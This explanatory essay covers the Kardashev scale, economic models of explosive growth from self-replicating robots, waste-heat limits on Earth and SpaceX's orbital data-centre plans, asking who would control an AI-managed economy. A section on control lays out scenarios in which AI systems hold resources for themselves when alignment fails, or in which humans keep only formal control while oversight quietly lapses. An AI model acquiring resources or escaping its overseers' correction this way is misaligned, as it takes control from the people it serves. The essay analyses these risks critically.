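# Who would run and control a civilisation at Kardashev-scale energy: AI management, human authority and ownership

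## What the Kardashev scale measures and what "control" means here

The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by how much power they use. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, proposed it in 1964 as a tool for thinking about aliens. Its three types are a civilisation like ours, one that uses the whole output of its star, and one that uses the output of its galaxy. Lately people have applied the scale to humanity's future, because artificial intelligence (AI) and robots might one day build more AI and robots without human labour. Energy use could then climb in decades through levels that ordinary growth would need centuries or millennia to reach. Machines would presumably do most of the managing in such a civilisation. That leaves open who would give them orders, who would own them, and whether anyone could change the arrangement afterwards.

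### Kardashev's types and Sagan's formula

Kardashev's 1964 paper, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", was about radio. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) recounts that Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a signal from another civilisation would have to be for radio astronomers to detect it with conventional methods. The required power was far beyond anything humans could transmit, so he sorted civilisations by the power they might have available. Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", which he put at about 4×10^12 watts. Type II uses the energy of its own star, about 4×10^26 watts, and Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4×10^37 watts. Type I civilisations, like ours, would listen for broadcasts from Types II and III.

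By that definition, humanity passed Type I long ago. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives world energy supply in 2025 as 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). That is an average of 1.9×10^13 watts, nearly five times Kardashev's figure.

The familiar claim that humanity has yet to reach Type I comes from a later version. In 1973 the American astronomer Carl Sagan, who found the gaps between the types too wide to be useful, suggested decimal steps: Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 at 10^17, and so on. He still had radio in mind and spoke of power used "for interstellar communication", a restriction that later users dropped. Sagan printed no equation, but his steps amount to

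K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Each tenfold rise in power adds 0.1 to K, and Types I, II and III fall at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts. For today's 1.9×10^13 watts the logarithm is 13.28. Subtract 6, divide by 10, and K is 0.73.

In a third reading, popular in books and journalism, a Type I civilisation uses all the sunlight that reaches its planet. Gurses cites a history of the scale that found no instance of this reading before 1994. The Earth intercepts about 1.7×10^17 watts, which is 17 times Sagan's threshold and some 40,000 times Kardashev's, so "reaching Type I" is ambiguous unless the writer gives a number. Sagan's version is the most convenient of the three because it defines each type as a fixed amount of power, regardless of how bright a civilisation's star is.

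### Nine doublings and forty-four doublings

Because the scale is logarithmic, the gap between 0.73 and 1 is a factor of about 500 in power. If we round today's power use to 2×10^13 watts, Sagan's Type I is about 9 doublings away (2^9 is 512). The Sun's output of 3.8×10^26 watts, nearly four times Sagan's Type II, is about 44 doublings away. These counts are the same whatever one thinks of AI, and all the disagreement is about how long each doubling takes.

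Kardashev assumed that power use grows by 1% a year, doubling every 70 years. Actual growth has been faster. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) gives an average of about 2% a year for the industrial era, and the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* reports a rise of 1.7% for 2025. The table shows what would happen if each rate held.

| Growth in power use | Doubling time | Years to Sagan's Type I | Years to the Sun's full output |
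|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year (Kardashev's assumption) | 70 years | 620 | 3,100 |
| 1.7% a year (2025) | 41 years | 370 | 1,800 |
| 2% a year (industrial-era average) | 35 years | 310 | 1,500 |
| 100% a year (one doubling a year) | 1 year | 9 | 44 |

These figures are calculations, not forecasts. In their paper *2060*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a machine-learning model on economic, population and climate data from 66 countries to forecast energy use. They expect the world to use 928 to 940 exajoules in 2060, which would bring K to 0.7474. Energy use would grow by more than half, but K would rise by only 0.02. They conclude that, on the present course, Type I may be millennia away. That is slower than every row of the table because their projected energy use rises in a nearly straight line rather than by a steady percentage.

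The forecast assumes that energy use will keep moving with output and population as it has in the past. Zhang and colleagues note that such models suit cases where the structure behind the data does not change substantially. A workforce that factories could manufacture would be a very substantial change. Their result is therefore a reasonable guide to a world without such a workforce, but weak evidence about whether one will exist.

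The bottom row of the table depends on that. Human populations cannot double in a year, so output cannot keep doubling yearly while production needs people. The argument that it could keep doubling rests on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, combined with robots and factories that can make all their own parts.

Faster growth would leave less time to change the laws on property and government. At 1% a year, reaching Type I would take some twenty-five generations, and each could rewrite those laws. At one doubling a year, it would take 9 years, so the people who owned the first factories could still own them at the end, and the officials who licensed them might still be in office. Exponential growth also puts most of the expansion at the end. An economy doubling every year would have only a thousandth of the Sun's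 power ten years before matching it. A rule about ownership or command that people agreed on while the industry was small would, if it lasted, govern an industry a thousand times larger a decade later.

### What a number in watts leaves out

The Kardashev scale counts every watt equally, whether it is used or wasted. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of primary energy in 2025, and roughly two-thirds of their energy is wasted in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. More than half of the power behind humanity's rating of 0.73 is therefore lost as heat before anyone can use it. If engineers replaced every coal plant with solar panels that delivered the same electricity, humanity's rating would fall. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), a preprint that proposes a different measure, criticises the scale more generally for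 giving a wasteful civilisation the same rating as one that puts equal power into sophisticated computation.

K also doesn't track how well people live, except loosely. World energy use has grown sixfold since the Energy Institute's annual review first appeared, 75 editions ago. Over the same period, according to figures in Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, the world economy grew fourteenfold and life expectancy rose by about half. Lives clearly improved as energy use grew, but not in fixed proportion, and the link might not hold once machines used most of the energy. Gurses estimates that data centres accounted for 0.7% of humanity's energy supply in 2025, including conversion losses. If that share rose to 99% and total supply stayed the same, K would not change.

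The Kardashev scale leaves out who decides what the power is for, and Kardashev's later work shows why. *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations* (Kardashev, 1985) assumes that only natural and scientific factors limit what a civilisation can do, and that civilisations have no internal limits on the scale of their activity, since "social conflicts may in fact be resolved". Kardashev then argues, by something like mathematical induction, that whatever the mass of a civilisation's constructions, the power it consumes and the information it holds, someone can recommend how to organise an activity with twice as much of each. He does not discuss who makes the recommendation or who has to accept it.

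The same paper lists six scenarios with Kardashev's subjective probabilities, from 60% for civilisations that merge across billions of light years to 10% for planetary civilisations that destroy themselves before contact. None of the scenarios concerns how a civilisation governs itself. Kardashev did expect that humans, as the weaker party, would undergo large social changes after contact with a supercivilisation, and that there would be an "ethnographic conservation Center on Earth".

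Measuring only energy use makes sense for astronomers, because a telescope would pick up the same waste heat from a democracy and a dictatorship. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State University, defends Sagan's version on similar grounds in an interview with Prisco, in *Elon Musk's plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*. He says it lets researchers describe how much energy a species uses without making assumptions about alien history. Problems arise when people treat the scale as a goal. Elon Musk has described SpaceX's 2026 request to launch up to a million satellites as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The "civilisation" in this case is a company with shareholders, a chief executive and a regulator whose permission it needs.

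### Four questions about control

Gurses has a notion of control too, but a physical one. In his proposed scale a "control operation" sets one two-state feature of matter to a value that someone specified in advance, and a civilisation's capability is the number of such operations it can perform each second. A civilisation could have immense control in that sense while most of its members had no say in anything. For relations among people, and between people and machines, the word covers at least four separate questions:

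- Who has decision authority, the power to make a decision and get others to carry it out?
- Who has title, meaning legally recognised ownership of a machine, a firm or a resource?
- Who benefits, in income, goods or services?
- Is the arrangement revocable, so that those who delegated a power could in practice take it back?

The answers can all differ, even in an ordinary institution such as a workplace pension fund set up as a trust. The trustees hold title to the shares and bonds. They hire an asset manager, who decides what to buy and sell and often how to vote the shares at company meetings. The members, who are current and former employees, receive the pensions. The trustees can revoke the manager's delegated powers by dismissing the manager at a few months' notice. The members are in a weaker position, since they usually cannot dismiss the trustees and cannot draw their money out before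 a certain age. If the fund owns a stake in an oil company, the manager, the trustees and the members each have some claim to "control" it.

Now suppose the trustees replace the asset manager with an AI system. Title stays where it was, the pensions still go to the members, and the contract still has its notice clause. Whether the trustees can use that clause depends on facts outside the contract. If every rival manager relies on the same system, and the last human analysts left the industry ten years ago, the trustees have a right they cannot use, and they may not even be able to tell whether they should use it. Revocability is the hardest of the four to judge from a document, and a civilisation that doubled its industry every year would have very little time to discover that it had lost the ability to revoke.

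### The answers people give

Aligned AI is AI that reliably pursues the intentions of whoever it acts for. The definition is meant to leave open who that is, and much of the disagreement about a high-energy civilisation is about that question.

The hopeful answer is that AI serves humanity broadly. Machines run most of the economy, but people set the aims through governments, markets or institutions that do not exist yet. The output reaches nearly everyone, and voters or owners can still change course. This requires a good outcome on all four questions.

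Even without a technical failure, a few people could control such a civilisation, because AI could be perfectly aligned with a single company, government or small group. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. An obedient machine workforce removes that check. Solving alignment completely would still not settle whether control is held by a few people or shared more widely, because in both cases the machines do as their principals intend.

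Others expect humans to keep only formal control. Shareholders still vote and ministers still sign, as the trustees did in the pension case, but the decisions have already been made and nobody is in a position to reject them. No one seizes power, and ownership records may look the same as before.

AI systems might also hold resources for themselves, either because alignment fails or because people choose to grant them property. Decision authority and benefit would then both pass to the machines, and title may follow. One outcome can also turn into another over time. If a small group of owners stopped checking what its machines did, it would move from the second answer to the third without noticing, and possibly on to the fourth.

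Many people think the expansion will not happen. Zhang and colleagues' forecast suggests as much, and Wright told Prisco that capturing the Sun's entire output is "not a realistic or desirable goal for humanity to be pursuing". If they are right, the energy figures in the table's bottom row are irrelevant. The four questions would still matter, because AI could take over the management of an economy that stays at K = 0.73, and people would need to know whether they could take back control.

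## How fast an economy of self-copying machines could grow

If a factory owner doubles the number of machines and hires nobody, output rises by much less than double, because there is nobody to run the new ones. Whole economies have the same problem. More workers would solve it, but factories can't make workers. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. At first people get more done, but eventually there is no one left to use the next laptop. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital, where capital means machines, buildings and other equipment.

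For most of history, more output led to more workers. Extra output meant extra food, more children survived, and a larger population had more ideas about how to produce things. On Davidson's figures, world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. Growth is called superexponential when its rate rises like this. From about 1880, richer families in developed countries had fewer children, so extra output stopped bringing extra people. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown by a steady rate of about 2% a year. Robots that could do any job would restore the old feedback loop, because people could again turn output into labour.

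Davidson admits that the ancient figures are shaky, and many economists see a single jump around the industrial revolution instead of a long acceleration. He put the probability of "explosive" growth by 2100 at more than 10%. Explosive growth means world output rising by more than 30% a year, which doubles it in under three years. He based his estimate on a chance of more than 30% that good enough AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows if it does.

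Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, asked how cheap an AI worker would have to be. In their simplest model technology stands still, and investors can spend the economy's savings on either machines or AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save. From 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain does, they put c at about $15,000. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, which is normal for a Western country. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way, and c leaves out the cost of robot bodies, so the threshold is much less exact than it looks. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in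 *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the wider literature and found that self-replicating machines robustly raise growth, even if AI does no research.

### From AI supervisors to very small machines

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organisation, where he and Rose Hadshar wrote *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which divides the process into three stages. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

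Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before manual work, so at first AI would direct human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones and get instructions as they went. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of 2 from bringing workers closer to the level of the best, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs. The factor of 3 looks high. Damon Binder looked at similar evidence on factories in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and concluded that only about a third of the productivity gap between strong and weak plants comes from things AI could fix, such as management. Whatever its size, the gain would happen only once, and even a tenfold increase is little more than three doublings.

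Lasting growth needs autonomous factories, in which robots make all the parts for more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the stock of robots would initially double in about a year.

The method they trust more compares the value factories produce with the value of their physical capital. According to the note, US manufacturing produced $2.6bn of value in 2022 using $5.4bn of physical capital. Both figures must be misprints for trillions, since Binder's data put private plant and equipment across the whole US economy at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio, 5.4 divided by 2.6, which is about two years. The note also prints the formula inverted, as output divided by capital, but its answer is correct. If new factories start producing as soon as they are built, the same ratio gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. Running the factories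 day and night, with AI making better use of the equipment, could cut that to a year or less.

Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the pace would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar payback time of under six months. But the number of robots can't double in five months if the factories that make them take a year or two to build. After allowing for this, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of roughly a year.

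Very small machines come last. Small things generally reproduce faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on speed. They support this with learning curves, which show that in many industries costs halve after production has doubled between one and five times. If robots cost half as much to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Suppose that costs halve every three doublings and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that would take three months each, and the whole infinite series would be over in six years.

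Some physical limit would stop growth before output became infinite. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) also has output going to infinity in finite time, and Davidson responds to complaints about such models by saying they can be informative before they break down. That is reasonable for the first few doublings, but the estimate for very small machines extends learning curves over a billionfold increase in robot numbers. Depending on the curve, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. Fruit flies show that small things can copy themselves quickly, but they don't have to build steel mills or other heavy industry.

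### Binder's calculation

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with a table of the whole US economy. Binder is a senior researcher at Coefficient Giving, a funder that was called Open Philanthropy when it published Davidson's 2021 report.

A hypothetical economy has $125bn of machinery and no human workers. Of this machinery, $75bn makes new machines worth $100bn a year, and the other $50bn produces materials and energy worth $50bn a year. The machine makers use $40bn of the materials and energy, and the materials industry itself uses the other $10bn. A tenth of all machinery, $12.5bn, wears out each year, so the stock grows by $87.5bn, or 70% of the original amount. If the new machines are divided between the two industries in the same proportions and start work at once, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and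 doubles in about one year (0.69 divided by 0.7).

Now suppose that every billion dollars of machinery needs a thousand people to run it, and everyone who could run it already has a job. The extra $87.5bn of machinery would stand idle, so nobody would build it. Real economies today are roughly in this position. If robots can do the work, they are one more kind of machine on the list.

With hundreds of industries the arithmetic needs matrices, but the logic is the same:

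(I − A − D) x = g B x

Here x lists the output of every industry and I is the identity matrix. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials used up, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment needed. The left side is the output that remains after materials and replacements, and the right side is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. The solution gives the fastest sustainable growth rate and the mix of industries that achieves it. (This rate is one divided by the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B.) The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum, and the economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output tables that supply the numbers.

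Binder fills in the matrices with 2017 US government data covering 402 industries. His technical write-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses the 398 for which the tables list an industry and its product under the same code. He then replaces each industry's spending on workers with spending on robots and computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Finally, he sets consumption to zero and solves for g, assuming no technology beyond what automation requires.

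At today's working hours, output doubles in 1.2 years. The table shows the cumulative effect of each complication if plants run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and replacement of fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
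| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
| An illustrative rate of saving | 0.32 | 26 months |

The results don't depend much on the price of robots. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time only rises from 11 months to 18, before accounting for the other complications. The United States doesn't seem to be a special case either, as Binder finds comparable rates for other rich countries. He thinks the true maximum growth rate is higher, because companies designed today's methods around expensive human labour. Using leaner methods, including some from as far back as 1947, when American industry used more workers and less machinery, he gets doubling times of four to eight months.

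These are maximum rates for an economy that makes almost nothing for people. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%, while consumer goods and services mostly disappear. Binder calculates that if people consumed half of the output and reinvested the rest, the economy and the flow of goods to people would both double every 20 months. Whoever controls the output therefore partly determines the growth rate by deciding how much to reinvest.

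### The first doubling is the slowest

No country has the economy in that table, so Binder also worked out how long it would take to reach it. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present US economy, assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, and looks for the fastest route to the high-growth mix without cutting anyone's consumption. Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a small base. Electricity grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

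In his central account, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. The first doubling could take only 2.4 years if plants run day and night and new ones start up instantly, or nearly seven if construction takes a year and people save only 30% of output. Robot numbers rise from almost nothing to more than 20 million around the fourth year. Prices of physical goods would rise at first because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and factories might hire more people for a while.

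If the first doubling takes four years, the second two and each of the rest one, the nine doublings to Sagan's Type I on the Kardashev scale would take 13 years instead of nine. This estimate assumes that the whole world could follow the American path, and it ignores the heat that so much power would release on Earth. Governments would still have about as long to adjust during the first doubling as during the next three combined.

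### Objections and replies

Most economists who doubt that growth would be so fast point to tasks that resist automation. In Jones and Tonetti's "weak links" model, every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Growth in their main simulation does eventually explode, but it builds very slowly, with output only 4% above its ordinary path in 2040 and 19% above in 2060. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the idea to manual work: if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is.

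Binder replies that workers freed from automated tasks can do the ones AI can't yet do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI could probably do those tasks too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which runaway growth is also possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

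Binder's reply works well for the first few doublings but less well for the Kardashev scale. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and Type I is nine doublings away. An economy with a fixed human workforce could reach Type I only if people were essential to no more than about one task in 500.

The last human task might also be supervision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the need to check the machines' work ultimately limits growth, even if AI does 99% of the work and human overseers only 1%. By Binder's arithmetic, that 1% would limit the expansion to a factor of 100. Owners who wanted to go further would have to let machines check machines, so the pressure to grow would push them to give up some human control.

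Slow adoption is a different kind of objection because it affects when the growth happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists pointed out that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take years to build and that businesses take time to adopt new tools. Binder's model includes construction delays, but it starts when machines can already do everything. He calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That's fair if the question is whether the expansion happens at all, but a few years could matter a great deal to a legislature trying to write ownership rules in time.

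Governments might also forbid self-copying machines. Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection more seriously than most and think regulation could be enough to prevent explosive growth, although it would generally need lasting global cooperation. Binder thinks such cooperation would fail because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours, and "someone would say yes". He also argues in a July 2026 interview, Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that competition makes restraint unstable. He may be right, but this is a prediction about politics, and the input-output tables are not evidence for it. A permissive country would still need chips and machine tools that other countries could refuse to sell.

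Scarce materials look like a less serious limit, at least at first. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would barely slow the whole economy. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, which would reduce the growth rate very little. Oil is the exception, because a fourfold expansion would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would make doubling times closer to two years than one. Binder's solar case assumed four hours of battery storage, and he agreed with a reader who objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply.

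His estimates for minerals stop at an economy ten times the present size, but Type I needs a factor of 500. At ten times, copper ore would already be approaching the grade below which extraction takes at least a hundred times more energy, and manufacturers would have to replace copper with aluminium where they could.

Chips may be a tighter constraint than ore. A commenter on Binder's first post argued that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is so complex and has such long lead times. Binder was sceptical because chips make up a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but he said he had not investigated the question in detail.

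Weak demand could also limit growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder notes that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for about three doublings. Beyond that, consumer demand alone may not be enough. Commenters on his post suggested that arms races and ideological projects to remake the world could add demand, and neither has an obvious limit. Growth to Type I probably depends on somebody powerful wanting it for reasons other than selling to the public.

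The same critique extends to the mathematics. In the models used by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, growth eventually fades unless doubling the capital at least doubles output. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that new ideas can make up the shortfall, and that on published estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, growth still accelerates if doubling the capital raises output by only about 60%. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the contribution from ideas to shrink towards zero. Binder's model avoids this dispute because it needs no new ideas. It assumes only that a second identical factory, with its own robots, materials and power, produces as much as the first, which is a much safer assumption until resources run short.

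### Why economists' forecasts are so much lower

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth forecasts. The highest is 30% a year or more by the end of this decade, from the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The lowest is a boost of about 0.12% a year, based on work by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu.

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu estimates what AI will add over ten years if many tasks remain hard for it to learn, while Binder asks what happens once it can do them all. Binder complains that economists usually "deny the premise", which is true of Acemoglu but less true of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. It asked experts about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, and they still expected growth of around 4% a year. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI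 to lift growth, but not transform it* reports the researchers' suggestion that participants may have anchored their answers, presumably to past growth. Another explanation is that the scenario covered many tasks but not all, and in a weak-links model the remaining tasks limit growth.

The two sides also measure different things. Economists forecast GDP, which values goods at their prices, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made manufactured goods almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever remained scarce, such as human care, and GDP could grow much more slowly than the quantity of steel or electricity. Energy use could therefore rise faster than a modest GDP forecast suggests. Binder's measure is the relevant one for the Kardashev scale, which is based on power use in watts.

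### What the observed record shows

Nothing on this scale has happened yet. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. World electricity generation took roughly a quarter of a century to double to its present level, compared with four years in Binder's build-out. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years, but they did so by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

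This record is weak evidence against the argument, which implies ordinary growth for as long as production needs people. It is better evidence about timing. In 2021 Davidson doubted that explosive growth would begin within two decades, partly because economic statistics showed no acceleration.

Binder's conclusion depends most on the assumption that physical production is fully automated. His other assumptions could be far off and the economy would still double every two or three years, but a single essential job that only people can do would eventually stop the expansion. He accepts this, and writes that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen, which "may be right". Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial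 explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

Binder's case for full automation is that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that robot bodies are already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. But Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. These examples show that machines can do skilled work when they are well controlled, but not that robots could do every job in construction, mining and repair cheaply enough to replace the people who do them now. Today's best systems are still at the stage of folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes.

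## Physical limits on Earth and the move to solar power in space

Heat would soon become a problem for an industry that doubled every year, and better robots couldn't solve it. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car engine warms the air directly, and the energy that moves the car turns into heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air it pushes aside. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat at once. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only when it gets warmer.

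### Why Type I would overheat the Earth

So far the effect is tiny. Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse effect of human emissions. But waste heat rises in step with energy use. Sagan's Type I is 10^16 watts, and the Earth's surface is 5.1×10^14 square metres. If all that power came from fuels such as uranium or deuterium (the heavy hydrogen used in fusion), the result would be

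10^16 / (5.1×10^14) ≈ 20 watts per square metre

Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds roughly 4 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. A Type I civilisation's energy use would therefore heat the planet as much as five doublings would, or a rise to 32 times the original concentration.

Balbi and Lingam convert heat into temperature with a simple formula:

ΔT = T × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

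Here T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin), Q is the waste heat and F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. The formula has a fourth root because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. For a Type I civilisation, the temperature rise ΔT is just under 6°C. The paper cites research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and other work in which a 12°C rise makes large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for mammals like us.

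The real warming would probably be worse, because the formula ignores changes in the atmosphere. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, the formula gives 1.2°C, while climate scientists' best estimate is about 3°C. Scaling up the formula's estimate for a Type I civilisation in the same proportion gives roughly 15°C.

Solar panels on the ground can add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the surface used to reflect and the panels now absorb. With perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, the added heat is about 30% of the power delivered, since the Earth reflects about 30% of its sunlight. Type I would then add 6 watts per square metre instead of 20. Real panels add more heat, because a panel that turns a quarter of the light into electricity has to absorb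 four times as much light as it delivers in power. The advantage disappears on a bright desert but would remain large over dark ground or sea.

Sunlight reaching the Earth's surface averages about 185 watts per square metre, counting nights and clouds, so such panels would yield about 46 watts per square metre. Reaching Type I would require covering roughly one and a half times the Earth's land area with them.

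### How soon heat would matter

Balbi and Lingam expect dangerous warming within about 1,000 years, counting from around 1800, if energy use grows 1% a year. Doubling the growth rate would halve that time. If industry doubled every year, waste heat would reach 2.5 watts per square metre, slightly less than the heating from human greenhouse gas emissions today. Governments would then have three years to respond before civilisation reached Type I.

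Balbi and Lingam also calculate the highest rating that a civilisation could reach before its planet lost its liquid water, and get K = 0.85 to 0.9. This looks like a mistake, because K = 0.9 means 10^15 watts, or 2 watts per square metre, which is less than the greenhouse heating they give for today. They seem to have entered the sunlight in multiples of what the Earth receives instead of in watts. With the units corrected, their formula gives about 1.2. That figure is for a planet that starts at the cold edge of the habitable zone. The Earth is near the hot edge, so its limit would be lower. The temperature estimates above don't depend on this calculation.

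*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives much shorter deadlines. AI's electricity use has lately grown by 15% a year. If total energy demand grew that fast, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, and demand would match the Sun's whole output after about 200. But the calculation starts from all the energy humanity uses, and AI used only 1.5% of electricity in 2024, well under 1% of energy. At 15% a year, AI would take about 40 years to reach the starting figure, so each date should be some 40 years later. Nachtrieb and Smith also list factors that could slow this growth, including electricity prices and more efficient chips. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain from a move into space.

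Past data can't show whether energy use will grow exponentially. According to *Kardashev's Conundrum*, a straight line and a 2% exponential curve fit the data for 1965 to 2024 equally well. If growth is linear, energy use rises by 2.4×10^11 watts every year, so Type I is about 40,000 years away and using the Sun's full output is over a quadrillion years away. But energy use doubled only twice in that period, and neither curve accounts for self-copying machines, which Zhang and colleagues' forecast also left out. The preprint rules out the exponential path partly because of waste heat, but that limit applies to a planet's surface, and collectors orbiting the Sun would radiate their heat into space.

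Beaming the power down to Earth would bring the heat down too. To get past the limit, people would have to move the machines into space and use the energy there. Computing is the easiest industry to move because its product is data.

### SpaceX's million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio frequencies in the United States, for permission to build data centres in orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, linked mainly by laser. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deployment deadlines.

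The FCC approved the request on 25 November 2026 but set deadlines. SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists them as one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX now calls the project Starmind. It told investors in May that launches could begin as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites*.

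The FCC's permission is narrow. According to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*, it covers backup radio links, and questions about debris remain open, particularly for satellites above 600 kilometres. SpaceX will have to submit more documents before it can deploy outside the conditions the FCC has already accepted. This could affect nearly the whole project, because all 998,240 satellites in the sample layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) are above 680 kilometres.

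Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите* reports that Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink executive, said each of SpaceX's orbital data-centre satellites will have an average power of 250 kilowatts. RBC-Ukraine's *До 1 миллиона спутников* gives a lower figure of about 120 kilowatts for the first model. A million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would have a total power of 2.5×10^11 watts. That alone corresponds to K = 0.54, but adding it to humanity's current energy use would raise K by less than 0.001. World energy use grew by more than 2.5×10^11 watts in 2025 alone.

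Musk's longer-term plans are far larger. In a memo about SpaceX's purchase of his AI company xAI, he saw a path to launching a terawatt (10^12 watts) of satellite capacity a year from Earth, Telecompetitor reports. He estimated that factories and an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon could raise this to 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year, according to Universe Today.

| Proposal | Power | Compared with world energy use today |
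|---|---|---|
| A million satellites at 120 kW | 1.2×10^11 W | 0.6% |
| A million satellites at 250 kW | 2.5×10^11 W | 1.3% |
| Musk's goal for launches from Earth | 10^12 W added each year | 5% each year |
| Musk's goal for launches from the Moon | 5×10^14 to 10^15 W added each year | 26 to 53 times each year |
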